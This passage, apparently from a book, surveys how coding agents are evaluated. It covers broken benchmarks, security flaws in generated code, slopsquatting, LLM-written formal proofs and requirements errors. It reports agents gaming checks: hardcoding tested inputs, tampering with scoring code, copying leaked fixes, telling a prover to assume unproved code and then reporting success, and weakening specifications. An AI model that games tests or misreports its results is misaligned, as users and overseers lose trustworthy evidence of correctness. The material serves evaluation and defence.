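OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. By July it had withdrawn that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

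An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. The two groups disagreed most about tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution, the same fault that let GenProg's overfitted repairs through. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the researchers and their agents.

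Even if the lower count is right, only 531 tasks, or 72.6%, were sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the broken ones, either because their tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but the two figures may be consistent, because a task with weak tests is broken but not unsolvable.

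OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it sells models that these benchmarks rank. But it had little to gain from casting doubt on high scores, and it was criticising one benchmark it had built and another it had recommended.

### Stronger tests and human reviewers

Adding tests can expose wrong programs that passed the original ones. Jiawei Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that generates many more inputs for each HumanEval problem and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. Scores fell, and the ranking of some models changed. They also found mistakes in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Extra inputs don't help if the reference solution is based on a misunderstanding of the task.

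Another way is to ask the people who maintain the software. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

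The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68%, so some rejections reflect the reviewer's taste or mood. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

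The maintainers rejected some of the patches for clumsy code or for ignoring the project's conventions, so a rejected patch wasn't necessarily wrong. They rejected others because the code, despite passing its tests, didn't fix the reported fault or broke something else. GPT-5's patches had more problems with code quality than those of the Claude models. The agents had only one attempt, while a programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer agents may do better.

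### Passing tests by cheating

An agent can also pass tests without attempting the task properly. It can edit the tests, find the answer somewhere, or write code that recognises the tested inputs. If the only failing test sets the tank's sensor to 2,125, or 8.5 bar, this line fixes it:

    if raw == 2125: open = True

The valve then opens at exactly 8.5 bar, but the controller's other faults remain. METR has caught models, including OpenAI's o3, tampering with the code that timed or scored their work.

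Such cheating is difficult to count, because a reviewer has to decide whether an odd piece of code is a trick or an honest mistake. In *ImpossibleBench*, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this problem by changing the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task. For the tank, the task might be to open the valve above 8 bar, while a test requires it to stay shut at 9 bar. An agent that follows the task description must fail, so any agent that passes has put the tests ahead of the user's instructions. Leading models often passed, and more capable models tended to pass more often.

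These results are more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where they can usually pass the tests honestly. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at solvable tasks, since they could no longer learn from failures. Making the test files read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing special cases like the line above. Some models cheated much less when clearly told to stop if the tests contradicted the task, or when given a way to report the contradiction.

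The available figures for models released in 2026 mostly concern models looking up answers. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that in 63% of its successes, it had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked these sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered it by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself.

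This is a second-hand report of one company's finding, but others noticed the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Compagna's *Recall, Not Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that found leaked answers in their workspace or recalled the original patch during a security benchmark. The benchmark was run by his employer, Endor Labs, which sells security tools.

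Looking up an existing fix is often the right thing to do at work, but it is a problem in a benchmark because the score is supposed to predict how well the agent will handle a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

### Early studies of security

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant based on Codex. The researchers gave it unfinished programs in which a careless completion would introduce a well-known security weakness. About 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Because the researchers deliberately chose risky situations, this figure is a poor estimate of how often Copilot's code is vulnerable in general.

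Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave volunteers programming tasks that required some knowledge of security. Some volunteers used an assistant based on Codex and others worked without one. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Models have improved so much since then that neither study is a guide to current error rates.

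Later researchers also score code on function and security together. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so scoring security alone would reward an agent for failing at its task.

### Programs that work but aren't secure

*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a model must write a web backend, the part of a website that runs on the server. The researchers tested each program's features and then attacked it. The best of the 11 models produced a correct and secure program for 35% of the tasks, and about half of the working programs were open to at least one attack.

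In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the code for 186 features from existing Python projects and asked agents to write it again. The agent that wrote the most working features used Claude 4 Sonnet. Of its results, 57.0% worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure.

One of the features was Django's password check. A secure version takes about the same time whether or not the password is usable. Claude's version returned immediately when there was no usable password to check, so an attacker could time the responses to work out which user names exist. Ordinary tests would not detect this flaw, because the function always returns the correct result.

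Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested newer models in October 2026. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent had to fill in the affected functions, write the affected files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do and didn't mention security. After the agent finished, the researchers ran hidden tests in a separate environment, copying over only the files the agent was allowed to change, which made cheating harder.

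Results from another study published that month, *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), are very different:

| Study and model | Code that works | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
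| *Secure and Functional Code Generation*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference, which at more than 60 points is too large to be explained by Claude Sonnet 5.5 being a newer model than Claude Fable 5. Wu and colleagues used only places where people had written vulnerable code. For the vulnerabilities they took from public records, they also favoured large projects and fixes that changed many lines. The 86.7% comes from 48 other tasks. Most everyday programming involves fewer difficult security decisions than Wu and colleagues' tasks, so their result does not show that three-quarters of agents' code is insecure. The 86.7% is also not a reliable guide for programs that handle passwords or payments.

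Several members of Wu's team work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One of those models, Qwen3.8-Max, drafted the instructions and helped to write the tests, and was also one of the six models tested. It came third, with 22.0% of its code both working and secure, so there is little sign that helping to prepare the evaluation improved its score.

### Which weaknesses agents avoid

Wu and colleagues trace one failure in which an agent using the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild part of a Java program that imports archives containing YAML, a text format for data. The agent wrote 207 lines, compiled the project and wrote its own test, which grew to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden feature tests but failed all four hidden security tests. The agent had used a YAML library in its default mode, in which an uploaded file can make the program create Java objects of the attacker's choice. Claude Fable 5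 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed. Choosing the safe mode changes only a few words of code, and a normal archive imports correctly in either mode.

Success rates also depended on the type of weakness. Averaged over the six models, these were the shares of tasks with working and secure code:

| Type of weakness | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Misuse of memory, such as writing past the end of a list | 34.3% |
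| Unsafe handling of file names and paths | 24.3% |
| Treating a user's input as a command | 23.9% |
| Letting people do things they have no right to do | 18.3% |
| Letting outsiders make the server contact other systems | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models do best with protections that careful programmers would include without being asked. An agent can see from the code that a list has ten places and that it shouldn't write to an eleventh, but the code usually doesn't show which information a company wants to keep private or who may change the tank's pressure limit. Somebody has to decide these things and tell the agent, which nobody did in these tasks.

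### Reminding the agent about security

An obvious remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues ran four of the models again with one extra sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

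The reminder removed many of the vulnerabilities in code from three of the models, which suggests that these models could already avoid them but had not done so. It changed the share of code that worked by about three percentage points at most, so it is well worth adding. But even GPT-5.6 Sol still failed more than half of the tasks, and the reminder hardly helped with vulnerabilities involving private information or requests to other systems.

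Other studies found smaller gains. In one, a security instruction raised the share of Claude Sonnet 5.5's programs that were secure from 87.1% to 91.2%, but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that met both conditions rose by only 1.2 points. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid in each task, but its share of working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Naming a weakness doesn't help much if the model can't work out where it would occur in the program.

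### Copying vulnerabilities from nearby code

Coding agents read the existing code in a project and imitate it, which usually helps their code match the rest of the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also imitate the faults in that code.

Researchers took 20 known memory faults in real C and C++ projects, hid the code around each fault and asked agents to write it again. Each project also had similar code elsewhere, which contained the necessary safety check in one version of the project but not in the other. The task was the same in both versions. The researchers then ran the agents' code on an input known to trigger the fault.

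All five agents in the test avoided the fault less often when similar code nearby was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided it in 91% of attempts when that code was secure, but in only 42% when it was not. The latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also have this problem.

The effect was much smaller when the agent didn't need the other code. In a second experiment, three of the agents each had to write a new web application in a folder next to unrelated applications. Insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours increased it by 4.4. Telling GLM 5.3 to follow the style of the existing code doubled the harm from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 points to 9. A warning not to copy bugs reduced the harm from insecure neighbours for some agents but also reduced the benefit from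 secure ones.

The 20 memory faults come from projects that Sun and colleagues selected for containing similar code, so the average drop of 35 points won't apply to every change an agent makes. The drop should still worry companies with a lot of old code, because if a project has one function without a safety check, an agent may write many more like it.

When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the fault in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that a separate review is an easy and useful precaution. But the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly report faults in sound code.

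### Package names that don't exist

Programmers usually install packages, ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes a program, it writes the names of these packages one token at a time, and it can produce a plausible name that belongs to no package. For the tank's controller, it might make up the name `pressure-sensor-utils`.

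If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But anyone can register an unused name, which allows an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. An attacker can ask a model common programming questions, note which package names it repeatedly invents, and publish malicious packages under those names. The next person who asks a similar question gets the same suggestion, and this time the installation works and runs the attacker's code.

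The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had a range of models write Python and JavaScript programs. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. When the researchers repeated a prompt that had produced an invented name, the models often produced the same name again.

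The models in that study are now old, and an agent that can search a registry has less need to guess package names. But an agent can also install a package before anyone has read its name. A company is better protected if its agents can install only packages from an approved list, because checking that a package exists does not help when the attacker has created it.

### Are people any better?

Most of the studies above cannot show whether agents make more mistakes than people. The maintainers in METR's study accepted a larger share of the human patches than of the AI ones, but the human patches had already been reviewed and revised, while the agents' patches were first attempts. METR warns against treating this as an equal comparison.

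The security benchmarks, by contrast, are unfair to human programmers. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had first written insecurely, so the original programmers would score zero. An agent that gets 12% of these right has avoided some mistakes that people made. But the benchmark leaves out every feature that people wrote securely the first time, and an agent might have got some of those wrong.

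Perry and colleagues made a fairer comparison because both groups of volunteers did the same tasks. Repeating their study with current agents would be valuable, especially if the researchers chose the tasks before knowing who would fail them, let everyone revise their work and checked all of it with the same hidden tests.

A lower error rate might not make software safer overall. If agents introduce half as many vulnerabilities per thousand lines as people do, but a company uses them to produce three times as much code, it ends up with one and a half times as many vulnerabilities.

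## Proving that generated code meets its specification

Tests miss many of the flaws in code written by agents. A proof covers every input, but proofs like those for Paris Métro line 14 took too much skilled work to be practical for most software. A language model can now write both the program and the proof, and an ordinary program, the proof checker, determines whether the proof is valid.

### How the model and the checker work together

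Most of this research uses three languages. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus adds verification to Rust, and Lean is a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that a verified program in all three consists of a specification, an implementation and a proof.

In Dafny and Verus, the model mostly writes hints for an SMT solver, which completes the proof by automatically checking whether a set of logical formulas can all be true. In Lean, the model usually has to write the proof steps itself. This is more work, but *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) points out that the model can then see which step went wrong, whereas a failed solver run can be hard to debug.

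Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used a simple loop for all three languages:

1. The model receives a specification with blanks for the code and the proof, and fills them in.
2. A script searches the model's text for known ways of bypassing the checker.
3. The checker runs on the completed file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks.

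### A valve function in Dafny

The B method example required the tank's valve to be open exactly when at least one of three sensor readings was above 2,000, or 8 bar. In Dafny, a function that does this for any number of sensors could look like this:

    method AnyHigh(r: seq<int>) returns (open: bool)
        ensures open <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < |r| && r[k] > 2000
    {
        open := false;
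        var i := 0;
        while i < |r|
            invariant 0 <= i <= |r|
            invariant open <==> exists k :: 0 <= k < i && r[k] > 2000
        {
            if r[i] > 2000 { open := true; }
            i := i + 1;
        }
    }

The `ensures` line is the specification, and `|r|` is the number of readings, which Dafny counts from 0. The two `invariant` lines are the proof hints. A loop invariant is a statement that must be true before the loop starts and after every pass. The second one here means that `open` is right for the first `i` readings. Dafny uses it to prove the specification in three steps:

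- Before the loop, `i` is 0 and `open` is false, which is right because the loop hasn't looked at any readings yet.
- If `open` is right for the first `i` readings, it is still right after the next pass, which sets it to true if the new reading is high and otherwise leaves it alone.
- When the loop ends, `i` equals the number of readings, so the invariant is now the same as the specification.

Dafny also proves that the loop stops and never reads past the end of the list.

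If the model's first attempt leaves out the second invariant, Dafny rejects the program even though the code is correct, because it relies only on the invariants to determine what the loop does to `open`. Dafny reports that the `ensures` line might not hold, and the model can add the missing invariant. If the model instead starts `i` at 1, the code skips the first sensor. Dafny then reports that the invariant might be false when the loop starts, since the first reading could be high while `open` is false.

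Invariants are often harder to find than this one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a loop reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 1234, `cur` is 123 and `res` is 4 after the first pass. The invariant is that continuing from the current pair always leads to the right answer, here 4321. Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant and finished the proof in about two minutes.

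### Why nobody has to trust the model

A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, so the model can make any number of bad attempts without making an accepted program less reliable. People have to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the model. Lean reduces every proof to elementary steps, however the model found it, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

Verification works only if the model can't change the specification or bypass the verifier. For example, a model can write `assume(false)`, which makes Verus treat a false statement as true. Anything follows from a false statement, so the solver then accepts every claim after it. A model could also replace the specification with `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The script used by Bursuc and colleagues blocks both tricks.

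*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that could not prove parts of an encryption program, told the prover to assume they were correct, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked code as outside the scope of the proof instead. Philipp couldn't ban that completely because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. A person therefore has to review each exclusion.

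Serbanuta and colleagues set stricter rules. The agent could fill in only the proof, and the theorem statement had to match the original exactly. Lean also had to confirm that the proof relied only on three standard axioms, which rules out unproved assumptions. They rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, many of them translated from one language to another. Nine models tried the ones that passed quality checks:

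| Language | Specifications collected | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. The Lean percentages also exclude a large group of tasks with weaker specifications. GPT-5 solved 38% of those tasks.

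Dafny is easier partly because its whole numbers have no upper limit, while a Verus proof has to show that no number gets too big for the computer to store. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics rather than from proofs about programs.

In 2025, models were much worse at writing proofs than at writing code. VERINA, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them on the first try, but a successful proof for only 4.9%. With up to 64 rounds of feedback from Lean, the best proof rate rose to 20.1%.

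Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, restoring missing proof hints | 782 | 68% (Claude 3 Opus, 2024) | 92.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| CLEVER, from an English description to proved code | 161 | 1 task (2025) | 59 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
| VeriContest, proofs only | 946, later 1,007 | 13.95% (GPT-5.5, 2026) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5, 2026) |

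The DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (2026), which describes a system that runs the model in a loop with the verifier. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second benchmark, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reported its later result.

The jump on VeriContest, a set of competition problems in Rust, is less sudden than it looks because the two models were tested under different conditions. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems and allowed Claude Opus 5.5 up to 40 submissions per proof, with unlimited trial runs of Lean. It proved 71% of the theorems on the first submission, and none needed more than seven. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792.

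For a closer comparison, the same model attempted 50 of the original Verus tasks, those with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten, so letting the model read the errors and try again accounts for much of the improvement. It may also have seen the published Verus proofs in training, whereas no Lean proofs existed for it to memorise.

Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the verifier, but they had little room to exaggerate because Lean checked the proofs. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved ten of the theorems on every attempt, at every effort setting. GPT-6.1 Sol did so for about 40 cents a proof, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

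These benchmarks consist mainly of small, self-contained problems, and models already solve nearly all the problems in some of them. *P3* (2026) introduces Lean4Commit0, which takes its tasks from real software libraries instead.

### Proofs of larger programs

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write about 75,900 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The software includes encryption methods, a secure web connection and a messaging client. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations for the whole collection. About a tenth of these came from an additional 1,800-line component that a person wrote.

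Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp spent about six of those hours on FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed around six weeks to write a similar version. Philipp estimates that the agents cut the human effort by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate rests on a single comparison.

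For most of the software, the proofs show only that the program won't fail in certain ways, such as reading past the end of a list. Philipp proved that a few parts, including the standard AES encryption method, produce correct results. The proofs don't show that FrodoKEM encrypts anything correctly.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, went much further. They used agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system that people had already written, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. They also found 11 bugs in xv6.

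The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, for example, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of errors. The proof applies to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler. However, every change to the source alters the machine code and breaks proofs, but agents could repair them within several hours.

The project still needed a lot of expert work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. In another project, a language model proved that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler is correct. According to *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), one of the researchers had earlier tried to write this proof by hand and put it aside.

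### What these proofs leave open

**The specification.** FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent wrote an encoding step that was correct only for the smallest. Every proof passed because none covered the encoded values. Published test values for the larger sizes revealed the error. In a program for SSH, a standard for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two pieces of data when calculating the encryption keys. The proofs passed again and the connection started normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, which is widely used and was written by other people.

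The xv6 team had a similar problem with its theorem about recovering files after a crash. The theorem assumed that the computer always restarts with a fresh disk, so there were no files to recover. An agent had noted this in a long project document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Philipp's proofs assume that the random number source and the network code are correct. They cover the SPARK source, but not the machine code that an unverified compiler produces from it. The xv6 proof depends on a formal description of the processor. While working on the proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found and corrected a mistake in that description, which had allowed one processor core to restore a memory setting that another had just deleted. A real chip could still differ from the description in other ways.

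A proof that a program's output is correct may not cover its timing. An encryption program can return the right result and still reveal its key through small differences in its running time. Philipp's proofs didn't cover this, so he tested for it with separate tools. A kernel that froze at startup would satisfy the xv6 theorem, so the researchers also ran xv6 to check that it worked. For the relief valve, someone would still have to show that the signal arrives in time.

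SMT solvers are large programs, and a bug in one could make it accept a false proof. One remedy is to have the solver produce a record of its reasoning that a smaller, verified program can check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, that wrote three such checkers in 87,245 lines of Rust. One checker had passed verification but could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in its output step. The agents' own checks missed this fault, but independent review and further testing caught it, along with others.

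### How often the specifications are wrong

If the agent writes the specification as well, it can make the proof easy by asking for too little. For the valve, it might write this:

    ensures open ==> exists k :: 0 <= k < |r| && r[k] > 2000

The specification is now a one-way implication, so the valve may open only if a reading is high, but it doesn't have to open when one is. A program that always keeps the valve shut satisfies this specification, and Dafny would accept it.

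*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. The researchers first rebuilt an earlier system for generating Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. On HumanEval's 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had proved nothing about whether their results were right. The example in the prompt had no `ensures` line either, so the result is more a warning about the 99.1% figure than a measure of what the model can do.

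Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an `ensures` line that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification file. This figure is easy to misread because the test checks only for the name of such a condition. It misses useful specifications written directly in the `ensures` line and counts named conditions that are always true.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires that reference. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on VeriContest. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or mistakes in the tests could also explain these failures.

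Researchers can also test a specification directly. In one VERINA task, the program removes the item at position 2, counting from 0, from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A good specification accepts the answer 1, 2, 4, 5 and rejects wrong answers such as 1, 2, 4. Vempaty and colleagues applied a check of this kind to 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) had an adequate specification. For the rest, the proof guaranteed less than the task required, or something different.

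GPT-5.5 showed a similar weakness on VeriContest, with 92.2% for code and 48.3% for specifications.

People also find specifications difficult to write. Sosso and colleagues used three agents to examine the 161 specifications in CLEVER, which came from human experts, and found faults in 80. The benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the tank, "if the pressure is high, the valve is open" is a sensible requirement, but "the pressure is high and the valve is open" would require the pressure always to be high, which no valve program can ensure.

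The same study found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for up to 98.8% of the tasks. The agents judged validity themselves, though the researchers inspected Claude's work. The tasks were also easier than VeriContest's, which probably explains much of the gap between this result and GPT-5.5's 48.3%.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions to their own benchmark tasks and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The success rate on such a benchmark therefore includes some proofs that code meets a faulty specification.

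### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply this kind of assurance to AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure, and should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to demonstrate that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability.

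The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the tank, the world model would include how fast the pressure can rise and how often valves stick. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that the tank bursts.

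The main objection, which Andrew Dickson made in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, is that a proof applies only to a model of the world. If the world model leaves out the scale that can block the sensor's pipe, the tank can burst even though the proof is valid. Harm to people is even harder to express in a formula, because whether a piece of medical advice or a chemical recipe does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

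Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be approximate. It can use probabilities and ranges instead of single values, and engineers can make it deliberately pessimistic. Supporters also suggest starting with narrow tasks. Dalrymple later led a programme at ARIA, a British research funder, that considered uses such as managing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and know what counts as a failure.

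These replies are convincing for the tank, because engineers already calculate risks for valves this way. They are much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, the kind of system most likely to exceed a capability threshold. A pessimistic model of what people might do with its answers would rule out most useful answers. Experts also got half of CLEVER's specifications wrong, and those were for small functions with worked examples. A law that required such proofs for every powerful AI system would, for now, effectively ban general-purpose ones. A requirement limited to AI that controls physical equipment would be more realistic.

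### Proofs about a neural network

Dafny proves that the valve function meets its specification without proving anything about the language model that wrote it. But if a neural network controls the valve directly, the network is the program, and the proof has to cover its weights. Proving that the software does the network's arithmetic correctly isn't enough, because the weights may still make the network open the valve at the wrong time.

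For a very small network, such a proof is easy. Suppose the network calculates a score from the pressure p and opens the valve if the score is above 2:

    score = max(0, p - 5) - 2 * max(0, 6 - p)

For any pressure from 8 to 16 bar, the first `max` is between 3 and 11. The second is 0, because 6 − p is negative. The score is therefore between 3 and 11, and the valve opens at every pressure in the range.

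In a larger network, each `max` may be zero for some inputs and not for others. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that rules out many combinations at once. They used it to prove properties of networks of about this size, built for an experimental aircraft collision-warning system.

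It would be hard to prove that a language model writes correct programs, because the model has billions of weights and nobody has a formula over tokens for that property. A property such as "opens the valve from 8 to 16 bar" is easier to state because it is a range of numbers. Checking each generated program separately avoids both difficulties, because the proof has to cover only that program.

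## When the requirements are wrong or incomplete

A generator that never made a mistake would turn every specification into a program that meets it, including the specifications that are wrong. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), wrote down what else has to be true:

    K, S ⊢ R

S is the specification, R is the requirement, and K is what the engineers believe about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from K and S together. For the pressure tank, K includes the beliefs that the reading matches the pressure and that the tank can hold 8 bar. Even a perfect generator guarantees only that the program meets S. PSA's consistency checks compared parts of S with each other, and a proof against a weak specification shows only that the program meets S, so neither would reveal that a belief in K is false.

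### Safety errors in the Voyager and Galileo software

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The study was not about generated code. Lutz classed 87 errors in Voyager and 122 in Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. For each one, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had caused it, and which working practices had made that mistake likely.

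About half of the safety-related errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were in functions that existed but did not do what the requirements specified. Others were missing operations, often checks that an input was reasonable, or faults in how the software interacted with other parts of the spacecraft. Some were wrong values in a condition or limit, like the tank's 8 bar. These errors were especially dangerous, and 73% of all errors of this kind were safety-related.

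The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. The other faults arose mainly because people had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, the requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

Testing caught these errors on two projects, so they do not show how often bad requirements cause accidents. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) reports that in almost all aerospace accidents involving software, the software behaved as designed but the design was unsafe. However, Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, found that several accident reports implicated the software without investigating how it was developed, so the evidence has gaps.

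Some missing requirements are easy to look for. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, ask whether the specification says what the software does when an input is out of range or when an expected input never arrives. The tank's specification covers neither case. Other gaps appear only once the system is in use. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements during deployment and afterwards.

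### The 737 MAX flight-control function

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down again by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. In simplified form, its specification was:

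    if the angle is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off:
        move the stabilizer to push the nose down

In October 2018 and March 2019 two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases one sensor reported an angle far steeper than the actual angle, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

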